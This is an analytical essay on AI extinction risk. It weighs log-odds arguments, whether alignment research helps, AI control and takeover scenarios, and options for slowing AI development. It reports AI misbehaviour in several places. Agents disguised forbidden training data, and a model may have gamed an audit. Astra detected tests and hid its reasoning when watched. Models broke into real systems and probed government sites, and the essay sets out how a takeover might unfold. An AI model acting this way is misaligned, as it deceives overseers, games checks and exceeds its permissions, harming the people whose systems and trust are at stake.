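A more mathematical objection in the comments is that maximising average log odds can lead people to choose a plan with a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is a gamble with an equal chance of leaving survival at 0.1% or at 1%. The gamble's overall chance of survival is 0.55%, so anyone who cares about survival itself should prefer it. But its average log odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so a person who maximises average log odds will choose the first plan.

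The same rule can also make knowledge look harmful. If humanity has already taken the gamble, learning the outcome doesn't change the overall chance of survival, but it lowers the log odds by about 0.8 bits on average. The commenter pointed out that a strict maximiser would therefore avoid learning it.

Above a 50% chance of survival, the rule errs in the opposite direction, toward too much risk. A safe plan with a 99.5% chance of survival is better than an even gamble between 99% and 99.9%, which averages 99.45%. But following the rule would mean choosing the gamble, because its average log odds are higher.

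One respondent defended log odds as a short-term guide by comparing survival to gambling with a limited bankroll. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because if she lost, she couldn't make the later bets. The respondent argued that it similarly makes sense to collect improvements that multiply together while the chance of survival is tiny. The respondent added that only the probability matters in the long run, and that people should stop pursuing gains in log odds once the chance of survival is no longer tiny.

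The critic found this distinction helpful and thought it belonged in the post, but argued that people who expect a series of gains should already include them in their estimate. If someone gives survival a 0.1% chance while confidently expecting ten more bits, the estimate is wrong, because ten bits would raise it to about 50%.

Another commenter gave a simpler answer, that a unit of measurement needn't be a unit of value. People count their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar matters equally. Bits also differ in how much they matter. Doubling the odds is always one bit, but it adds about 1,700 times as many percentage points starting from a probability of 50% as from 0.01%. Yudkowsky seems to accept this in practice, because he wrote that efforts matter more when the curve is steeper. Bits can help describe what an action achieves, but anyone deciding between actions has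 to convert them back into probabilities.

### Does effort add log odds steadily?

The curve converts log odds into probability. It doesn't show how much a year of research or a million dollars will change the log odds, and no measurement shows that each additional unit of effort changes them by the same amount.

A commenter did describe one set of assumptions under which it would. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research reaches a threshold T. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, so treat it as spread around an average m. If the spread follows a logistic distribution of width s, the log odds of success are

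x = (m − T)/s

Raising the average quality by one unit then adds 1/s to the log odds, wherever the threshold is. This would justify the opening example if the optimist and the pessimist also agreed on s.

The result depends on the shape of the distribution. With a bell curve, moving the average from four standard deviations below the threshold to three multiplies the odds of success by about 43, while the same improvement in quality multiplies them by only about 5 if the average starts one standard deviation below. A pessimist, who assumes the lower starting point, would therefore count more bits from the same improvement, although the chance of success would still only rise from about 0.003% to 0.13%.

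Extra effort may also fail to improve the research. A comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes Yudkowsky as no longer believing that current civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks its institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus. If he is right, decades of ordinary effort could add very little until smarter people exist, as he hopes they will. Some efforts might even subtract bits. Yudkowsky warned that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because they take resources from better work.

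Some actions can't be treated as small steps along a curve. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) models extinction as the result of a disaster passing through several stages, such as originating and then scaling up. The risk is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose that product is 99%. Halving the chance that the disaster originates, with the later stages unchanged, cuts the risk to 49.5% and adds 6.7 bits to the log odds of survival. If the risk started at 1%, the same halving would add only about one bit. Halving a probability close to certainty would be extremely hard, but if people managed it, the benefit would be large even near the bottom of the curve.

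A halt to building superintelligence works on an early stage in this way. Ruth puts the risk at 90% with superintelligence and 5% without it, so on her figures a halt would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 95%. That multiplies the odds of survival by 171, a gain of about 7.4 bits. Even if she put survival at only 1% with superintelligence, she could still put it at 95% without it. The slope at 1% describes small improvements made while someone builds superintelligence, so it doesn't measure the effect of nobody building it.

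She still has to allow for the chance that a campaign for a halt fails. On her original figures, each percentage point by which the campaign lowers the chance of anyone building superintelligence adds 0.85 points to the chance of survival. This relationship is linear, so the effect of each point doesn't shrink at either extreme. But political effort can still have little effect if a halt is very unlikely to begin with. If a halt had only a one-in-a-million chance, doubling that chance would add less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of survival.

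## Whether safety research can change the odds

A halt would lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. Alignment researchers are trying to lower the risk of catastrophe if someone builds it anyway. Ruth put that risk at 90%, and pessimists argue that more research of the present kind would barely change it. But parts of their argument show only that the problem is hard, and people can make good progress on hard problems. Pessimists need a further reason to conclude that effort is nearly useless.

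### One attempt at the dangerous level

Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the "first critical try", his phrase in *AGI Ruin* for the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it kills everybody if it is misaligned. Such an AI might be able to design molecular machines, or hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can study weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot try again if this one is misaligned.

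Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working on each independent attempt. People with 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for people with one attempt. If research raised the chance per attempt to 20%, people with one attempt would gain ten percentage points, while people with 50 would gain only about half a point. The lack of retries therefore makes the problem far harder, but it also makes preparation more valuable, so it gives no reason to think research is futile.

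The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since a poisoned drinker can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Engineers also got the moon landing right the first time, because they had learned enough from less dangerous tests. AI would be different if people couldn't learn enough from safer cases, which Carlsmith treats as a separate claim that needs its own support.

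He also thinks people might avoid some critical tries. A single AI can't take over if the rest of the world keeps enough power and good enough defences to stop it. Preventing a group of AIs from taking over together is harder, because people will probably need some advanced AIs to restrain others, and the AIs doing the restraining could join the takeover. Developers could try to prevent the AIs from coordinating privately, although he doubts that this would hold back highly superintelligent systems. Such measures could reduce the risk even if nobody had fully solved alignment.

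### Whether lessons carry over

Most safety research would be useless if lessons from weaker systems didn't carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky points out that developers can't let an AI kill them and then correct it, so they have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour lasting under very different ones. A system that can't overpower its makers never faces a real choice about whether to do so, and a more capable one might behave well to deceive them. Yudkowsky guesses that this deception would appear about midway among a superintelligence's alignment problems. If so, around half of those problems would first appear after developers could no longer trust what they saw.

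Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people became clever enough, they invented contraception. He expects a similar break in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that AI will at some point work very well in areas far outside its training, and that its alignment won't keep up.

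A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the safe and deadly situations differ, but thinks they may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The comparison leaves out the case pessimists fear most, a machine with a reason to behave differently once it arrives. But the commenter is right that pointing out a difference doesn't show that failure is likely. Evolution is a single case, and it happened without anyone examining minds or trying to correct their goals.

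The speed of AI progress also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, argues that its pessimism depends on a very fast jump to superintelligence, and that if researchers had three years with AIs of roughly human ability, it would be much harder to judge whether a takeover was likely.

### Plans that fail together

In 2022 Soares reviewed other researchers' plans and concluded that most of them didn't address the sharp left turn. One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and truth is a much trickier concept. Another plan was to train a second system to interpret what the first one knows. He expected the second system to fail to understand concepts that the first had invented. If it became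 capable enough to understand them, it would need aligning too. Soares had made up his colleagues' side of each dialogue, and he warned that he might be misrepresenting them.

Adding more plans helps less when they all depend on the same unsolved problem. If ten plans each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 65%. But if all ten depended on a problem with a 10% chance of turning out well, and each had an independent 50% chance of working if it did, one plan would give a 5% chance of success and ten would give just under 10%. A thousand more plans couldn't raise the total above 10%, but progress that raised the shared problem's chance of turning out well to 20% would double it.

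This supports the view that more of the same research would do little to change the odds, but it is also a reason to work on the shared problem, as Soares himself concluded. He called the problem neglected and welcomed one colleague's attempt to solve it, though he doubted it would work. He also endorsed putting more effort into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, because better tools would help even if they didn't solve the central problem.

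Yudkowsky doubts that institutions can tell real alignment work from bogus work, and wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. If he is right, even redirecting the money won't help until somebody improves the field's judgement.

However, he also thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making an AI less than certain to kill everyone, and that people who managed this could probably get that chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. On this view, research achieves very little until people reach a certain level of understanding, and then it achieves an enormous amount, rather than making steady progress along the logistic curve. So a long run of failures needn't show that the next advance will be worthless, unless one knows how far away that level is.

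### The claim that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can ever fully control a superintelligence, however much time they have to work on it. He compares the search for permanently safe AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine. His view is more pessimistic than that of Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is possible in principle.

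Part of his case rests on sound mathematics. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether running a given program would harm people. For any harmless program T, one could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker would reveal whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) gives a proof along these lines.

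The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program, but not one that approves a few programs it can prove safe and rejects everything else, including many harmless ones. Developers don't need to judge every possible program, because they choose which one to build. Nobody has anything close to a proof that a modern AI system is safe, but the theorem doesn't show that this practical gap is permanent.

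Yampolskiy also uses a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no AI can follow every conceivable instruction, but not that an AI can't reliably refrain from killing people.

His other arguments are informal. He thinks that less intelligent beings can't fully predict or understand a more intelligent one, and that a system making enormous numbers of decisions will eventually make a fatal one. A constant 1% risk each year would leave only a 37% chance of getting through a century. But if the risk started at 1% and people halved it every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 98%. The conclusion depends on whether the risk keeps falling, which is what researchers are trying to influence.

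Even if Yampolskiy is right that perfect control of AI is impossible, safety research wouldn't be pointless. When his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* came out in 2024, he said that AI might never be 100% safe but that people could make it safer in proportion to their efforts. Without perfect control, the risk could still be as different as 90% or 1%, and lowering it from 90% to 1% would be worth a great deal of work.

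### Learning from weaker AI, and putting it to work

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear alarm beforehand, and that the first critical try has to succeed. But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before then, by reproducing alignment failures on a small scale and seeing which remedies work. Nothing forces companies to pass a test before the dangerous stage, and he thinks this mainly makes the institutional problem worse, because they can press ahead without having solved alignment.

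He gives a similar answer about deception. Researchers can study it in advance, and solving it would let them see the problems it hides and start on them. If they fail, those other problems hardly matter, because deception alone is enough to kill everyone.

Christiano also expects AI to contribute to alignment research before it can easily overpower humanity. People would have to check its work, but checking is usually much easier than coming up with the ideas. Yudkowsky answers that humans can't check the outputs that matter most. If an AI's plan relies on facts that nobody else knows, people can't work out all of its consequences.

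Timing could also spoil this plan. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks the difficulty will be stopping at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises the worry that an AI research assistant would also speed up the rest of the company. Building an unaligned AI is probably easier than building an aligned one, so the assistant might help more with building an unaligned one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much human alignment work already brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If so, safety research can substantially raise the probability of catastrophe.

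In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from several years ago, Christiano guessed that much better understanding and preparation might cut a 10% risk to 5%. So few people worked on the problem that he thought one more might achieve a thousandth of this change, lowering the risk by 1 in 20,000. He considered even this small an effect worthwhile.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the research funder Open Philanthropy, suggested that modest competence might be enough to avoid catastrophe. In *Success without dignity* (2023), a title that plays on Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, he imagined developers using fairly basic methods on AIs of roughly human ability. They would reward good behaviour accurately, set AIs to check one another and look for signs of trouble. With some luck, this would get useful work out of the AIs. Developers could then run a great many copies to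 improve alignment, security and monitoring before anyone built something much stronger, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence at the first step. Karnofsky didn't recommend counting on this luck, but if modest competence might succeed, a little more could make a considerable difference.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) presents a similar strategy for early AGI, in which developers focus on catching and fixing misalignment even if they can't prevent it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity* (2026), host Nathan Labenz also hopes that several imperfect layers of defence will add up. He still puts P(doom) anywhere from 10% to 90%, but says that alignment techniques have worked better than he expected.

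If four layered safeguards each fail 30% of the time, and they fail independently, all four will fail together less than 1% of the time. But if one clever deception gets past all four, the combined failure rate is still 30%. Soares makes the same objection to research plans. An AI that isn't much smarter than its overseers is less likely to find such a deception, so Karnofsky's case is strongest if AIs stay near human level for a while.

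### What automated researchers did in 2026

Researchers have already tried handing alignment research to AI. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment with agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

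Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model on one chip for about half an hour, and get a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

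(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on one and ignoring the others.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence that lessons carry over from one system to another, though only between weak systems. This also depended on varied tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark,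 the improvement didn't generalise.

The comparison with people favors the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea every time. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' best result, 85%, with the average for the human proposals, 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

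The fixes also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in half of them. The safeguard against lost ability missed these drops because its test was too small to detect anything less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but some had tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

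In a test closer to what Christiano had in mind, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards this same audit, so the 65% may partly reflect skill at passing it. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts also produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

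Suppose one person thinks that current methods will keep working all the way to superintelligence, and another thinks they will work only until an AI can overpower its makers. Both would have expected the August results, which showed success on small models, so the results are only weak evidence for the first view. If they were 90% likely under the first view and 80% likely under the second, someone who gave the first view a 20% chance should now give it about 22%.

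The results are stronger evidence against the claim that extra research produces mostly noise. Cheap automated work clearly reduced several bad behaviours that researchers know how to measure. But Yudkowsky's complaint was about recognising progress on the central problem, and Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had measures. They say their findings may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures may appear only over days of work and take many long runs to study.

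### One problem caught and another missed

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

In Yudkowsky's 2022 story about DeepMind, the managers hear a warning and carry on. Here a company held back a release after its tests found a problem, so work on testing does seem able to change decisions. This is only one case, though, and it concerned a product launch. As in the story, a warning doesn't by itself show anyone how to build a safer system. The tests also caught visible problem behaviour, and a superintelligence trying to pass the tests might not show any.

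Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. In an assessment of these incidents that September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that the faulty reasoning involved was less common in its newer models, which it suspects is due to changes in training.

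Christiano could fairly cite this as an example of people learning from a failure they survived. A pessimist would reply that Anthropic learned about the problem from the break-ins, after its tests had missed it, and that nobody would get to add a new test after similar break-ins by a superintelligence.

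## Whether AI development can be slowed or stopped

If alignment research might not be ready in time, people could build AI more slowly or not build superintelligence at all. By Ruth's figures, a halt would be enormously valuable, but she would still need to know whether anyone can bring one about, and many people who work on AI think nobody can.

### Why restraint might be futile

The case that AI development can't be slowed usually starts with competition between companies. A developer that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better model and attract customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every company can agree that a slowdown would be safer and still refuse to go first. In 2025, OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released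 a high-risk system without them.

A government could force its companies to stop developing AI, but it would then worry about foreign companies. Randan Steinhauser, who has worked on political campaigns in more than 30 American states, told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that she often hears Republicans say "if we don't do it, China's gonna do it."

Even an agreement between today's leading companies and countries might not last. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so actors with less and less computing power become able to build dangerous AI. If five organisations can build it and each has an independent 10% chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, the chance that all five keep to it that year is 59%. With 50 organisations, it is about 0.5%.

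People can doubt that global coordination on safe AI will happen without expecting doom. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that such coordination is no longer plausible, but his P(doom) has fallen to 5%. He is looking to aligned AI systems to recognise shared notions of good and form coalitions to defend them.

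### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing its development much too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complains of a double standard, because they had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, yet called it unrealistic to ask others not to build a bad one. She wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but she thought the first guess should be that it probably was.

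Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own research and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. She also lists nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make those countries more competitive and no treaty coordinates their restraint.

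Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These cases refute the idea that every useful technology arrives as fast as engineers can make it. They are weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold, because most of these restraints can survive a violation. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him, and the general restraint on modifying people continued. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could kill everyone. Grace also cites nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive case of coordination, but several countries already had nuclear weapons when they agreed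 to stop others from getting them.

One of her examples does address the spread of ideas. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues tried to stop published nuclear research from helping Germany. Scientists could submit a paper to a journal to establish that they had made a discovery first, and ask it to delay publication indefinitely. AI researchers could delay publishing better algorithms in a similar way, although this wouldn't stop others from discovering them too.

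Grace adds that coordination doesn't require a world government or even a treaty. For example, the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, because almost nobody wants to. If building a certain AI would kill its builders, coordinating not to build it mainly requires that people know this. Other restraints spread through stigma, or because countries with similar interests pass similar laws. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown.

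The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expects regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also fears that campaigning for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that asking them to be careful isn't a betrayal. Her examples also show that regulators sometimes hold back research that could cure diseases.

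### When racing makes sense

People who think restraint is futile often compare AI to an arms race. Grace tests the comparison with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds.

She then adds a 50% chance that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. One player's average results are now:

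| This player | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −1 | −6 |
| Holds back | 0 | −10 |

The −1 is the average of gaining nine units if the world survives and losing eleven if it doesn't. Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build.

The result depends on the probability of destruction, p. A player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, which is worse than holding back once p is above 45%. If the other player is building, joining in is better until p reaches 90%. So below 45% the game is still an arms race, above 90% nobody should build, and in between each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

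Grace made these numbers up, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. If destruction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, a player who expects the other to hold back does better by also holding back at a probability of only about 8%. The threshold for a player who expects the other to build stays at 90%, because abstaining then can't prevent the destruction.

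Higher stakes also reduce how much the players must trust each other. If the chance of destruction is 50% and ten units are at stake, a player should hold back only if the other is more than 80% likely to do so. With 100 units at stake, an 8% chance is enough. This suggests that distrust between governments matters less than people often assume. Disagreement about the danger is a harder problem. A government that puts the chance of destruction at 2% should build in either version of the game, even if it is certain that its rival won't. Inspections can't resolve this disagreement, because they can only reassure a government about what its rival is doing.

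Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. The other side then does best by putting everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because a rival winning with some safety is better than either side winning with none. Grace admits that these models are flawed and that plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the answer. Still, anyone who argues that competition forces AI companies to race has to defend particular numbers.

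### What a delay has to change

Alexander's point that a pause mostly postpones the danger applies to any delay. Suppose the risk is 50% if someone builds superintelligence now. If everyone stops for three years and then resumes with the same methods, institutions and rivalries, the risk is still 50%. If changes in these cut the odds of catastrophe by a fifth each year, the risk falls to 34%.

Safety research is the obvious use of the time, but Grace mentions others. International politics changes often, so countries that can't cooperate this year may be able to in three years. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020, so during a one-year delay people might come to support several more years. She also thinks regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two.

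A lasting ban could lower the risk even if alignment research made no progress, but it would have to keep working every year. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 13 or 14 years. If it collapsed after that long, it would have been a long delay, whose value would depend partly on what people had done in the meantime.

Some delays could do harm. If companies stopped training larger models while factories kept producing chips, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have less time to learn from systems of intermediate ability. Grace accepts that faster progress now might make later progress smoother. Safety research may also be more useful when researchers have more advanced AI to study. If developers can pause only for a limited time, it might be better to wait until AI is close to a dangerous level of ability.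 She thinks these arguments could go either way.

### How an agreement might work

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition of countries led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems.

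The draft measures scale by the total number of calculations used to train a model. Because the countries don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify what the owners were using them for. Tracking chips makes sense because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

Limiting training wouldn't be enough by itself, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of calculations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer who stayed within the limit could train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computing. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal dealt with this by lowering the limit over time. MIRI's draft also bans research that would produce such improvements or make the agreement harder to verify.

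The draft therefore answers each part of the futility argument. Every company in a participating country faces the same limit, governments can check on each other, and controls on chips and research slow the fall in costs. The ban on research looks like the weakest part, since a small group can work on algorithms without a large data centre. The drafters concede that new methods of building AI could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it didn't exist.

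Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed slowing AI development rather than halting it. Under his "Plan A", which he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the United States and China would agree to make the transition to much more powerful AI take longer. They would also try to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even with the slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A relies on people using the extra time well while AI continues to improve, whereas MIRI wants that improvement to stop first.

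### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano made a more urgent case in his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. His coin-flip estimate comes from these lectures and applies to the fastest and easiest route to advanced AI, which he hopes developers won't take. He places much of the risk over the next three years towards the end of that period, but sees meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, but was speaking only for himself.

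He doesn't expect progress to stall by itself in time to help. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told the audience that AI can't improve at its current pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. He thinks AI is about to speed up research on AI itself, much as it had just sped up mathematics. This could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything.

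The first lecture explains why such agents might turn against people. Developers train AI models by rewarding them for high scores, and some models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to score well. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the available fixes are promising but partial. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

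In the second lecture he describes how a takeover could succeed. AIs could have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, could control drones and robots, and could develop new weapons. He also explains why shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. In the third he discusses remedies, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most.

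In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if they went ahead at full speed. These estimates are roughly consistent with his coin flip, since the risk would be about 17% if half of the one-in-three cases ended in a takeover.

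He also explains in the interview why he doesn't want to wait. If a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that somebody would steal or leak the system or the techniques for building it. Its rivals would then have the dangerous technology too, and the company might no longer be able to slow down even if its models were visibly going wrong. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also doubts that they can assess risks well enough to notice problems in time.

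This is a strong reply to the suggestion that developers should save their limited delay for later. A company can't rely on stopping at the dangerous level if stopping then would hand the technology to somebody else. The reply assumes that companies would use a pause to improve security, and that they could improve it faster than spies learned to get around it. Christiano also recognises that slowing down has dangers. According to BetaKit, he warned that not using powerful AI is risky when other people, companies and nations are using it.

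Christiano's alarm is notable partly because he came to it late. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

### What companies and governments did in 2026

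Competition doesn't make restraint impossible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, while its rivals carried on. Rodriguez says AI companies almost never do this.

The pause gave researchers time to test Astra, but the results were inconclusive. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, Astra detected that researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

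OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition makes the pause more promising than one lasting a fixed number of weeks. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and nothing obliges its competitors to wait.

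Employees of leading AI companies also called for restraint, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did the same in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but they don't limit how fast a company trains its models.

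Governments also acted, but none of their steps limited the pace of development. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries would need to talk before agreeing on anything like MIRI's treaty, but a dialogue doesn't itself limit the size of training runs or give inspectors access to data centres.

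None of these measures legally prevents a company from training a more powerful model. In November, after all of them, Christiano was still warning of a trajectory on which superintelligence might be a year away. The events do show that a leading company can stop for weeks while others continue, and that the American and Chinese governments are willing to discuss the danger. A sceptic could have expected this, since a short pause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up the race, and a dialogue requires very little of a government.

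Public opinion may matter more in the long run. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Steinhauser's husband Brendan, a Republican strategist who helped build the Tea Party movement, told Shapira that Trump's supporters want safeguards and that money from technology companies probably won't change their minds. If they are right, Byrnes assumed too quickly that voters would always side with the technology.

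### Whether predicting doom helps to cause it

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also objects to some of those who warn about AI because they present doom as inevitable, and argues that this belief could be self-fulfilling. Voters who think nothing can help have no reason to demand a treaty, and researchers who expect every plan to fail may stop looking for a better one. In Grace's game, a player who is sure that the other will build has a reason to build too, even if both would have preferred to hold back.

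Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their prediction is conditional, and that they publicise it so that governments will prevent the condition from being met. They can also make the same charge against AI researchers, citing Yudkowsky's 2023 complaint about them, because the belief that most directly keeps the race going is that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

This answer works better for the book than for Yudkowsky's despairing post of April 2022. Pessimism of that kind discouraged one leading alignment researcher but helped draw a reader of the post into the field, and two anecdotes aren't enough to tell whether it lowers effort overall. Even if it does, the forecast could still be right, just as a doctor's accurate prognosis can discourage a patient.

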